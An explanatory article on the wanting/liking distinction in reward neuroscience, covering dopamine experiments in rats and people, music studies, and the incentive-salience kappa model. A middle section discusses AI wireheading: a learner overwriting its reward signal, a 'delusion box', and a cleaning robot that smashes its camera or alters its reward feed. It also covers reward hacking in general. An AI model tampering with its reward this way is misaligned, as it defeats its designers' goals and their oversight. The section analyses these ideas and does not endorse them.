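# Wanting, liking and hijacked reward: does seizing a reward signal bring bliss or craving?

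## What do "wanting", "liking" and "hijacked reward" mean?

In neuroscience, wanting and liking are two components of reward that usually occur together but depend on different brain systems. Wanting is the motivational pull that a reward, or something that predicts it, exerts on a person or an animal. Liking is the pleasure of the reward when it arrives. The psychologist Kent Berridge and colleagues began to separate the two in the late 1980s, after experiments on rats gave unexpected results, and the distinction now underlies an influential theory of drug addiction. It also bears on what happens when an agent, whether a brain or a machine, gains direct control of its own reward. The agent might end up in something like bliss if reward is pleasure, or something more like craving if reward is mostly pull.

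### Wanting, liking and learning

A person can keep wanting a food after they have mostly stopped liking it. For example, a guest at a party enjoys the first handful of crisps from a bowl. By the fifth, the guest would admit that they taste like salty cardboard, but still reaches for more whenever the bowl is in view. If someone moves the bowl to another room, the urge soon fades.

The technical name for wanting is incentive salience. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, define it as a type of motivation that promotes approach toward rewards and consumption of them. It attaches both to rewards and to cues, which are sights, sounds or situations that have come to predict a reward (the bowl, in the guest's case). A cue with incentive salience draws attention and approach, and it triggers a burst of effort to get the reward it predicts. Animals will even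 work for the cue alone. A cue can still attract people who know there is nothing to gain. For example, some crack cocaine users scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine.

Liking is the hedonic impact of a reward, and researchers can measure it without asking people how they feel. Sweet tastes make newborn babies lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, while bitter tastes make them gape. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. Human adults can also rate their pleasure in words, but these ratings may not always match their facial reactions.

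Much of the literature puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses the marks for processes that an observer can detect and that may or may not reach consciousness. Their conscious counterparts are feelings of desire and pleasure. Wanting also differs from having a goal, which depends on memory and on beliefs about what an action will bring. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited a few minutes. Waiting was much harder when they could see a marshmallow. Their goal was the same either way, but seeing the marshmallow strengthened their urge to eat it.

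The best evidence that wanting can occur without felt desire comes from a study of cocaine users that Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. One button delivered saline, and the other delivered a dose of cocaine too low to produce pleasure, arousal or any detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users reported that both buttons were worthless and gave only saline, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge read this as wanting without felt desire or felt pleasure. That reading is reasonable, but in 2009 Berridge and colleagues had listed a very low dose of intravenous cocaine among their examples of unconscious *liking*. The button presses show that something unfelt influenced the choice, but not which component of reward it was.

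Other evidence of unfelt reactions comes from people without addictions. In an experiment that Berridge recounts, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

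The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux rejects this usage. He holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that verbal report is the only reliable way to assess one. Berridge replies that anyone may define the word that way, but a definition doesn't determine how the mind works, and people often report their own reactions poorly. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters here because bliss is a felt state. A rat licking its lips is evidence of a hedonic reaction, but concluding that the rat feels pleasure requires a further inference.

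Reward has one more component, which is learning: the associations and predictions that experience leaves behind. Knowing that a cue predicts food is different from feeling drawn to the cue. Berridge and colleagues separate the two with a simple arrangement in which a lever slides out of the wall of a rat's cage and food then drops into a tray. Some rats run to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, as though trying to eat it. Others run to the tray. The lever predicts the food equally well for every rat, so the prediction alone cannot explain why only some of them treat the lever as attractive. (The rats at the tray nibble and bite too. They have not escaped the pull, which in their case has settled on a different object.)

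### Dopamine and its reputation

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. The dopamine cells of most interest for reward sit in the midbrain and send fibers forward to the nucleus accumbens, along a pathway called the mesolimbic system. Most researchers now think this system generates wanting, but for years most took it for the brain's pleasure mechanism, and they had respectable grounds. Many rewards release dopamine, and drugs that block its receptors make animals gradually stop working for food, much as they stop when the food no longer comes. The neuroscientist Roy Wise inferred that the drugs had taken away the pleasure of the food, and he wrote that the brain turned dopamine signals into "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". But an animal might also stop working because it no longer wants the food, even if it would still enjoy eating it. Later experiments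 that measured wanting and liking separately persuaded Berridge, and gradually most of the field, of the current view. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, still defend the position that dopamine-related systems generate wanting and different circuitry generates liking. Traces of the older idea still appear, even in the writing of prominent addiction researchers.

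### Reward in a learning machine

Computer scientists use the word "reward" for something much simpler, a number. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Sutton and Barto describe the main parts of reinforcement learning in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject.

The number is the reward signal, written r. The learner receives one at every step, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each situation. It can be a simple lookup table or a long search, and it is enough by itself to determine behavior. Reward influences behavior by changing the policy. If an action leads to low reward, the learner becomes less likely to choose it in that situation again.

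Value, written V, is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. It often differs from the reward available now. For someone who wants bread, standing in line at a bakery has low reward because it provides no bread yet, but high value because it leads to bread. Learners of this kind choose by value. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased we are with our situation. The comparison helps a beginner, but the mathematics works the same whether or not the learner feels anything.

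Values start out as guesses, and the learner has to correct them. The usual method compares the estimate for one situation with what the next step reveals, and the gap between the two is the prediction error, written δ (the Greek letter delta). Richard Sutton introduced this technique, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a tutorial for beginners, gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation reads:

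δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

- r is the reward that has just arrived.
- V(next) is the estimated value of the situation the learner has just entered.
- V(now) is the value the learner had assigned to the situation it was in before the step.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.

Suppose a robot that collects empty cans is in a corridor, to which it has assigned a value of 4. It rolls into a kitchen, to which it has assigned a value of 5, and picks up a can on the way, receiving a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The corridor turned out better than the robot had estimated, so the robot raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate, and if it is set to 0.1, the corridor's value rises from 4 to 4.15.

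Two variations on this example show how much the reward and the prediction error can differ. If there had been no can, r would have been 0 and the prediction error 0.5, because reaching the kitchen was better than predicted even without a reward. If the robot makes the original trip many times, always finding a can, while the kitchen's value stays at 5, the corridor's value climbs toward 5.5. At that point the error is 1 + 4.5 − 5.5, or zero, so the robot learns nothing more from the reward of 1 that it still receives on every trip.

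### Hijacked reward

Reward machinery normally responds to events, such as sugar on the tongue or a can in the robot's gripper. Reward is hijacked when something drives that machinery directly, without the events it evolved or was designed to track. This is commonly called wireheading, a term from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969, a man is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved, with a device plugged into his skull that feeds current to the pleasure center of his brain. Niven calls users of such devices "wireheads".

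The idea came from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a bar to switch on the current, though they got nothing else for it. Norgren (2015), a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, explains in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that psychologists of the day treated reinforcement as a synonym for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. They therefore counted the bar-pressing as evidence of pleasure more or less by definition.

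Writers on artificial intelligence applied the idea to machines. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets a learning program raise the reward it observes, and argued that a reinforcement learner would choose to use it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's bar, because in each case the agent's own action increases its reward.

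The word "wireheading" now covers several different things. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short post written for AI safety researchers, uses it only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. In a computer, that could mean overwriting the place in memory that holds r. The post's biological example is a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. The reward function is the part of the system that computes r from the situation. Tampering with its inputs is different, because the function still works as designed, but on false evidence.

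One commenter on the post illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera detects trash. The robot could smash the camera, so that the reward function detects no trash and r rises. It could instead alter the feed that carries r to the learning algorithm, so that a high number arrives whatever the camera shows. It could also rewrite the reward function, which the post lists separately. A rough human parallel to smashing the camera is eating an artificial sweetener, which tastes sweet without containing sugar. Putting an electrode in the brain is closer to altering the feed. All these cases differ from ordinary reward hacking, in which the agent does change the world, but in a way its designers did not intend.

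The parallel between the electrode and the altered feed is imperfect, however. In a simple reinforcement learner, r is a single number that enters the algorithm at an identifiable point. A brain has no single point like that, so an electrode or a drug acts on part of a circuit that handles wanting, liking and learning by partly separate means. Only experiments can show which of these it affects.

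This complicates a familiar argument about advanced AI, which could be called the idle-wirehead prediction. On this prediction, an artificial agent able to set its own reward would do so, and would then have no reason to do anything more. The prediction may assume that the agent would like the reward it seized, when the agent may only want it. People who picture reward as pleasure can easily believe the prediction, since an agent with unlimited pleasure would seem to lack nothing.

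## Does dopamine carry pleasure or motivation?

Whether a rat or a person with a hijacked dopamine system would enjoy the result depends on what dopamine does. Wise's view that dopamine blockers take the pleasure out of food is part of the broader anhedonia hypothesis (anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure). The hypothesis also covers sex, addictive drugs, and the sights and sounds that animals have learned to associate with rewards. On this view, dopamine carries every kind of pleasure, so anyone who could turn it up at will should be very happy.

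Several findings supported the hypothesis that dopamine carries pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, list the events that activate dopamine systems: food, sex, addictive drugs, electrical stimulation of brain sites where rats will work to receive it and, in people, even a video game about tank combat. Because dopamine responds to so many pleasures, it was a natural candidate for what they have in common. The hypothesis also explained why rats on dopamine blockers gradually stop working for food. If the drugs only impaired movement, the rats should do badly from the start, but rats that found each pellet disappointing would work less and less.

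The timing was harder to explain. If dopamine is pleasure, it should peak when the animal has the reward. But in trained monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells fired at a light that predicted food and often stayed quiet when the food reached the mouth. In rats pressing a lever for heroin, Kiyatkin and Rebec found that presumed dopamine cells became more and more active during the 40 seconds before the press, when the rat was searching hardest, and slowed down once the drug was in its body. Wise's defenders had a reply, which is that a cue for something pleasant can become pleasant itself. Berridge and Robinson accepted that recordings of this kind could not rule the hypothesis out. (The monkey results also fit the idea that dopamine signals a prediction error, which the next section takes up.)

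To find out whether dopamine carries pleasure or motivation, researchers had to change dopamine and then measure pleasure separately from motivation. The usual measures could not separate the two, because pressing a bar, choosing one food over another, returning to a place and eating a meal all require the animal to pursue something.

### Reading a rat's face

The taste-reactivity test gets around this by bringing the reward to the animal. Experimenters implant a thin tube that opens inside the rat's cheek. They put the rat in a transparent chamber and run a milliliter of solution into its mouth over one minute. A mirror under the floor reflects the rat's face into a video camera, and an observer scores the tape in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. Berridge and Robinson sorted the reactions into three groups:

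- **Liking:** rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licks.
- **Disgust:** gapes, chin rubs, face washing, flailing forelimbs, treading with the paws, and moving about the chamber.
- **Neutral:** rhythmic mouth movements, and letting the solution drip out.

Each gape counts as one event, while rhythmic tongue protrusions count as one event for every two seconds they last, so that a long bout of licking does not dominate the score.

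The test is useful here because it works even in animals that cannot eat voluntarily. The rat does not have to seek, choose or even swallow the sugar.

One reason to take a protruding tongue as a sign of liking is that babies, apes, monkeys and rats react similarly, and the similarity fades as the species become more distantly related. Babies show the reactions on the day they are born, before they could have learned to perform them for others. The timing is also suggestive. Gorillas gape slowly and rats quickly, and a single formula based on the adult weight of the species fits both. Infants already match the tempo of their species' adults despite being much smaller, so the tempo seems to come from the brain rather than the mechanics of the jaw.

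The stronger evidence is that the reactions depend on a taste's value to the animal and not just its chemistry. Morphine, which increases eating, makes rats show more liking reactions to sweetness and fewer disgust reactions to unpleasant tastes. If a sweet taste has made a rat ill, the rat later gapes at it. A simple reflex to sugar would not change in this way.

None of this establishes that the rat feels anything. The test also covers only tastes, so it cannot show whether a rat enjoys company, warmth or stimulation from an electrode.

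### Rats without dopamine

When Berridge first gave rats dopamine blockers and filmed their faces, he still believed that dopamine carried pleasure. Robinson and Berridge recall that he expected the drugs to reduce liking reactions to sweetness and perhaps increase disgust, but the drugs changed neither.

Linda Parker and colleagues challenged that result. They reported that pimozide, one of the blockers, did reduce liking reactions if the taste stayed in the mouth for more than a few minutes. This mattered because Wise's hypothesis could explain why rats taper off only if their pleasure faded slowly. The rival laboratories then re-examined the question together and could not reproduce the effect. According to Berridge and Robinson, by 1998 every laboratory that had studied the question agreed that the blockers do not change liking reactions. Wise also withdrew the claim that dopamine blockade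 reduces pleasure.

A drug leaves some dopamine signaling in place, so the more drastic test was to destroy the dopamine cells with 6-hydroxydopamine, a fairly selective toxin. Rats that have lost most of their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. An early experiment found that such rats had normal liking reactions, but it had destroyed only 85% of the dopamine on average, and nobody had measured what remained in the nucleus accumbens. Jane Stewart had also raised the concern that the lesion might have disconnected the face from the forebrain, so that the forebrain no longer found anything pleasant while the brainstem went on producing reflexes.

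Berridge and Robinson designed a second study to meet these objections. They injected the toxin into 28 rats and a harmless solution into 10 others. Two of the 28 died, and four were disqualified because they began eating again. The final analysis covered the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests, 17 days after surgery. The experimenters kept them alive by feeding them sweetened condensed milk and water through a stomach tube.

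These 12 rats reacted to sugar about as often as the healthy rats did, and they gaped at bitter quinine just as much. They also reacted more to a strong sugar solution than to a weak one, as healthy rats do.

The dopamine loss usually quoted from this work, 98 to 99%, applies to only some of the 12 rats. On average, the rats lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the large upper part of the striatum, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight of them lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, but still only 85% in the accumbens. Just three lost more than 99% in both. The claim that liking survives without dopamine in the accumbens, the part most theories of reward focus on, therefore rests on three animals. With so few rats, the study could have missed a modest drop in pleasure, but the results don't point in that direction. The eight rats with severe neostriatal loss averaged 5.9 liking reactions,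 against 3.3 in the healthy group.

The next experiment dealt with Stewart's worry. The experimenters gave eight of the lesioned rats a new sweet drink and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such pairings the rats gaped at the drink they had previously licked, just like healthy rats. Rats whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected can't learn this. So in the lesioned rats the forebrain must still have been evaluating the taste and passing the verdict on to the face. (One of the three most depleted rats went on making liking reactions as often as before, but it added disgust reactions as the others did.)

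Finally, Berridge and Robinson gave lesioned rats diazepam, a tranquilizer that makes food more palatable to them. Their liking reactions to sugar increased as much as those of healthy rats. In the three rats with the greatest dopamine loss, the number of these reactions rose from about 5 to about 14, although three rats are too few for statistical significance. If the lesions had removed the rats' capacity for pleasure, diazepam should not have had this effect.

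The rats had lost any inclination to get the sugar. This is the main reason to think that dopamine is necessary for wanting but not for liking.

### Rats and mice with too much dopamine

A hijacked reward system usually has too much dopamine activity, so experiments that raise dopamine resemble it more closely than experiments that remove dopamine. They also test whether extra dopamine increases liking, which it might do even if liking survives without dopamine.

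Wyvell and Berridge tested this by injecting amphetamine, which makes cells release dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats. The rats had learned to press a lever for sugar and, in separate sessions, to associate a cue with sugar. They received no sugar during the lever test. Amphetamine made them press much more when the cue appeared, but it didn't increase their liking reactions when sugar was put into their mouths.

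Peciña and colleagues found a similar result without injections in mutant mice that clear dopamine slowly and so always have too much of it. On a runway with something sweet at the far end, these mice set off sooner, paused less and headed more directly for the goal than ordinary mice. Their facial reactions showed no extra liking for the sweetness. In several such experiments, raising dopamine slightly *lowered* the number of liking reactions, and nobody has fully explained why.

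If dopamine only adds pull, as the newer account holds, it isn't obvious why Wise's rats started out working normally on a dopamine blocker and slowed down with experience. Berridge proposes that each reward normally renews the pull of the cues that led to it, and that this renewal needs dopamine. He added this step to the theory specifically to explain the slowdown, and he has called it somewhat messy.

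### Dopamine drugs in people

People can say what they feel, though their reports bring other uncertainties. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies that suppressed dopamine in people, some with receptor blockers and others with a diet that lowers the brain's production of dopamine. Participants reported wanting rewards such as food, cocaine or heroin less, but they rated the pleasure as highly as before.

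Parkinson's disease is a natural version of the lesion experiment because it kills dopamine cells. In studies, patients rated sugar, or chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, as pleasant as healthy people did, even when the patients were apathetic about rewards in general. These ratings conflict with doctors' frequent description of patients as anhedonic. The test is imperfect because the disease depletes dopamine more in the movement-related striatum than in the nucleus accumbens.

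Someone can be anhedonic and still enjoy a milkshake, perhaps because of how clinicians measure anhedonia. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, point out that the standard questionnaires ask people to imagine a pleasure, such as watching a beautiful sunset in an isolated spot, or to describe what they have been like for most of their adult lives. Someone who no longer looks forward to anything may well give gloomy answers, regardless of how they would feel during the experience itself. In depression and schizophrenia too, Rømer Thomsen and colleagues find impaired wanting and learning, while some conscious liking seems surprisingly intact.

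The most direct attempt to repeat the rat experiment in people gave less clear results. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (*Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, 2020) gave 131 healthy volunteers amisulpride (which blocks dopamine receptors), naltrexone (which blocks receptors for the brain's own opioids) or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handgrip to improve their chances of getting a sip of chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. They rated how much they wanted and liked each reward, while electrodes on their faces recorded activity in the muscles used for frowning and smiling.

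Neither drug changed people's ratings of liking or wanting, but with either drug they squeezed less hard for the milk. On a scale that topped out at each person's maximum grip, they squeezed at about 75 with amisulpride and 74 with naltrexone, compared with 80 with the placebo. Neither drug reduced how hard they squeezed for the strokes.

People's facial reactions gave tentative support to the division seen in rats. On the placebo, their smiling muscles contracted more while they received rewards they liked more. This pattern was weaker with amisulpride and reversed with naltrexone. The effect did not pass the study's correction for multiple tests, though a separate Bayesian analysis supported it.

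Naltrexone's effect on effort shows that opioids contribute to wanting as well as liking. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports another experiment with the same two drugs, in which naltrexone lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted everyday items such as batteries and candles. So wanting does not depend on dopamine alone, though dopamine may still be specialized for it.

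Brain scans have not cleared things up. Grimm, Nägele and colleagues (2020), in *No effect of a dopaminergic modulation fMRI task by amisulpride and L-DOPA*, scanned 45 volunteers as they waited for a chance to win money. Neither amisulpride nor L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, changed the signal of anticipation. A later experiment, *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, also found that amisulpride left anticipation unchanged, but it reduced the response of the caudate, part of the neostriatum, when the money arrived. On a simple wanting-only account one would expect the opposite. (A response to winning isn't necessarily pleasure, however. It could equally reflect learning.)

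These mixed results limit what the human studies can show. If a dose is too weak to change how much people want something, its failure to change how much they like it means very little. Some studies are informative because the drug clearly lowered wanting without changing liking, but the rat experiments are still stronger evidence.

### The trouble with music

The best evidence that dopamine does affect pleasure comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) had 27 healthy people listen to music in three sessions. They took levodopa (L-DOPA) in one session, risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, in another, and a lactose placebo in the third. Neither the listeners nor the experimenters knew which was given when. Levodopa increased both the pleasure of the music and the motivation to hear it,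 and risperidone reduced both.

These results are a serious problem for the view that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. The same people took every drug, and levodopa and risperidone had opposite effects. Risperidone also acts on other chemical systems, but that would not explain levodopa's effect. Unlike rats, the listeners could also report how they felt. In a summary for ICREA, a Catalan research institution, Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, who led the research group, says that the findings challenge the evidence from animals. He suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional role in human pleasure, particularly for abstract rewards like music.

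Drug studies of music fit poorly with Berridge's view. If opioids produce musical pleasure, blocking them should reduce it. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies. The earliest found that naltrexone reduced the pleasure of music. The two later studies did not, though opioid drugs changed physical signs of arousal in both. Dopamine drugs, by contrast, did change what listeners said they felt.

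One possible reply is that music is poorly suited to separating wanting from liking, because much of the pleasure of a song comes from waiting for the chorus and then getting it, whereas sugar is pleasant the moment it touches the tongue. A drug that strengthened the anticipation could make the song more enjoyable without directly affecting the brain systems that produce liking. This is plausible, but Ferreri's experiment doesn't test it, and a critic could fairly object that it protects the theory from the one kind of reward that seems to contradict it.

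Newer scanning studies give the reply some support. Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026), in *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, measured one type of dopamine receptor in 15 people. The participants heard instrumental music in its original form and in a version made harshly dissonant by playing it in three keys at once. They rated the originals 84 out of 100 for pleasantness and the dissonant versions 31. Both versions changed the receptor measurement in the striatum slightly compared with silence, but the average value was 1.22 for each. The measurement also did not correlate with individual ratings. This looks more like a response to arousal than to pleasure. However, the sample was small, everyone heard the same pieces regardless of taste, and an earlier study of a different dopamine receptor had found dopamine release at moments of peak emotion.

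Putkinen and colleagues looked at opioid receptors instead, in 15 women who listened to their own favorite music. Those who had more chills showed less binding of a radioactive tracer in the nucleus accumbens. The tracer competes with the brain's own opioids, so less binding usually means that more opioid is present. This fits the idea that opioids produce the pleasure. But across the group, music raised tracer binding in several regions, which by the same logic would suggest less opioid. The study links opioid receptors to musical pleasure, but it doesn't make clear what they do.

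Together, the music studies are good evidence that dopamine can affect the pleasure people feel. They give much less support to Wise's hypothesis, which implies that losing dopamine should also take the pleasure out of sugar.

### "We want because we like"

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects more generally that researchers have made too much of a separation between wanting and liking that rarely occurs in ordinary life. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that "normally, we want because we like". Genes specify certain things as rewards, such as a sweet taste, and the same specification makes an animal work for them and enjoy them. It would be wasteful for evolution to specify separately what an animal pursues and what it enjoys.

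Rolls's main evidence comes from meals, where wanting and liking for a particular food fall together. When people eat one food until they are full, their rating of its pleasantness drops to about zero or slightly below, and they stop eating it. If they are then offered a different food as a surprise second course, they find it pleasant and eat more. Rolls found the same pattern in single brain cells of monkeys. After the monkeys had had their fill of glucose, the cells stopped responding to it but still responded to peanuts.

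Rolls also doubts the measurements. Animals with only a brainstem and babies born without most of the brain still react to tastes with their faces, so he thinks these reactions may have little to do with the reward value that guides behavior. He warns that an animal trained for long enough will respond out of habit even when it no longer values the reward, which an observer could easily mistake for wanting without liking.

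The objection about habits is weak against the amphetamine experiment, because those rats learned about the cue and the lever in separate sessions and had no chance to form a habit of pressing when the cue came on. The objection about the brainstem is partly right, since an animal can make facial reactions without a forebrain, but the lesioned rats that learned to gape at a sweet drink were using their forebrains. It remains unclear whether they felt any pleasure. Rolls would prefer to judge reward value by what an animal will work for, but then animal experiments could not settle the disagreement, because an animal that had lost only its wanting would also count as having lost its liking.

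Berridge and Robinson are closer to Rolls than they sound on how wanting and liking normally relate. They say that liking and learning ordinarily coordinate wanting, and claim only that this link can break. Rolls accepts that stimulating the mesolimbic dopamine system can increase wanting without increasing liking, that blocking dopamine in people can reduce wanting without reducing liking, and that something similar may happen in addiction. He regards these cases as departures from the norm, mostly caused by artificial interference with dopamine.

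Injecting amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens is artificial, which is a good reason not to generalize from the results to everyday motivation. This is a much weaker objection for hijacked reward, because a hijack is also an artificial interference. At a meal, wanting and liking change together because the food acts on both. A drug or device that drives the dopamine system directly bypasses the food, which removes the usual reason to expect pleasure to increase with wanting. A less selective intervention might also reach the opioid circuits and increase both.

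## How can a reward be wanted more without being liked more?

Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats work harder for sugar without making them enjoy it more. A drug could do this in at least two ways. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that it amplifies the wanting triggered by cues the animal already knows. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposes that it corrupts learning, so that the animal's estimate of the drug's value keeps rising. Amplified wanting should appear at once and fade with the drug, while a corrupted estimate should build up over many doses and remain afterwards.

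### Turning up the pull of a cue

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a cue's value is a stored number that changes only when the learner meets the cue again and finds out what follows. Appetite doesn't seem to work like this. The smell of bread attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten, and people don't have to relearn what bread is like each time they get hungry.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a factor written κ (the Greek letter kappa), which rescales the pull of a cue at the moment the animal meets it. The multiplicative form of their equation is:

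pull = κ × r + γV(next)

- The pull is the incentive salience of the cue right now.
- r is the reward that the animal has learned to expect with the cue.
- κ is a positive number that depends on the state of the body and brain. It is 1 if that state is the same as during training, higher if the animal is hungry or on amphetamine, and lower if it is full.
- γV(next) is the discounted value of whatever comes later, as in the formula for the prediction error.

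When κ is 1, the pull equals the value an ordinary learner would have stored. Changing κ immediately changes the pull but not the stored value. A person can therefore feel strongly drawn to something while correctly predicting that it will not be worth having.

Each appetite has its own κ, so hunger strengthens the pull of food cues but has little effect on cues for water. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how the brain matches each κ to the right cues. The idea that a cue and a bodily state jointly produce motivation predates the model and comes from the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Berridge sees the same rule in the experiment where faces shown too briefly to notice changed how much people drank, but only if they were already thirsty.

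### The salt experiments

Hunger is a poor test of the κ model because every animal has been hungry before. A rat may have learned that food tastes better on an empty stomach. To rule this out, experimenters needed a bodily state their rats had never been in. Salt deficiency is ideal because laboratory food contains plenty of salt.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths through a tube, because rats will not normally drink anything so salty. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who is Berridge's co-author on the theory of addiction.) Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a distinctive sound played. Another lever on the opposite wall, with its own sound, appeared before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was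 followed by nothing. The 12 rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt by the next day. They then presented the salt lever again, without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it reappeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not made them keener on levers in general.

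The rats had always found the salt disgusting. A learner that relies on stored values could not have behaved this way, because its value for the salt lever would have been negative. Seeing the lever without salt could at most have raised that value toward zero.

Two further observations support the κ model. When the experimenters did follow the lever with salt later that day, the rats now liked the salt, but the lever did not become more attractive. Once the rats had recovered their salt balance, the lever became much less attractive, even though they had not tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

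Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment, in which researchers played tones and recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the nucleus accumbens. In normal rats, the cells fired strongly at a tone that predicted sugar but not at one that predicted intense salt. In salt-deprived rats, the cells fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted any salt while deprived.

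A rat that knew the lever meant salt, and somehow knew that it needed salt, could have inferred that the lever now signaled something good. Zhang and colleagues concede that a program that looks ahead and recalculates the value of each outcome might be able to do this. But rats often fail at similar inferences. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and then gave them an aversion to it. The rats kept pressing as before until they had tasted the sugar water again and found it unpleasant.

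A LessWrong post, *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, starts from the apparent contradiction between the salt result and findings of this kind. Robinson and Berridge propose that rats fail when they must choose an action by remembering what it earned, whereas the salt-deprived rats had a cue in front of them, and their bodily state could directly change how strongly it attracted them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because a salt shortage and an acquired aversion may change the value of a taste in different ways.

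The timing also makes planning a less likely explanation. When rats on amphetamine pressed a lever for sugar, the extra pressing started and stopped with a cue that lasted about 30 seconds, although the drug was active throughout. A rat with a plan to get sugar would have no obvious reason to drop the plan each time the cue ended.

The salt experiments show that a bodily state can change how strongly a cue attracts an animal without new learning, but they do not show wanting rising alone, because the rats came to *like* salt as well. When they tasted it again, they made about 40 times as many liking reactions as on any earlier day. Most of them licked their lips at the lever before any salt arrived.

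### Reversing a dislike

The salt results were also a problem for the multiplicative equation, because multiplying a negative learned value by a positive κ can't make it positive. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and κ is 3, the equation gives −3, so the salt-deprived rat should find the lever even more repulsive.

Zhang and colleagues could have allowed κ to be negative, but that would have reversed the order of the rat's preferences. If a mild brine is worth −0.2 and a strong one −1, multiplying both by −3 gives 0.6 and 3, and the brine that the rat hated most becomes its favorite. They chose instead to add the logarithm of κ for cases in which a dislike becomes an attraction or the reverse:

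pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

When κ is 10, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, which raises the mild brine to 2.1 and the strong one to 1.3. Both are now attractive, and the rat still prefers the mild one, as salt-deprived rats do.

It seems arbitrary to have one rule for strengthening an attraction and another for reversing a dislike. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) shows that multiplication can account for both if a taste has several attributes, each with its own weight. A strong brine relieves a salt shortage, but it also threatens to overload the body with salt. In the paper's illustration, a moderate brine scores 0.5 for relief and 0 for overload, while a strong one scores 1 and −1. The weight on overload is always 2. When the weight on relief is 1, the weighted scores add up to 0.5 for the moderate brine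 and −1 for the strong one. When a greater need raises that weight to 3, the totals are 1.5 and 1, so both brines are attractive, but the moderate one is still better.

Smith and Read picked these numbers to show that the arithmetic can work, so the example is not evidence that rat brains do it this way. In their version, a drug that hijacked reward by raising the weight on one attribute would leave the other weights unchanged, so a person could be strongly drawn to something whose drawbacks seemed as bad as ever.

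### Amphetamine and the nearest cue

Experiments with amphetamine are a better test of whether wanting can rise by itself, because the drug does not increase liking for sugar. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. In the multiplicative equation, κ multiplies only the reward that comes directly with a cue, not the value of later events. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, the second cue normally has a pull of 1 and the first a pull of 0.9. If amphetamine raises κ to 3, the equation predicts that the second cue's pull will rise to 3 and the first cue's will stay at 0.9.

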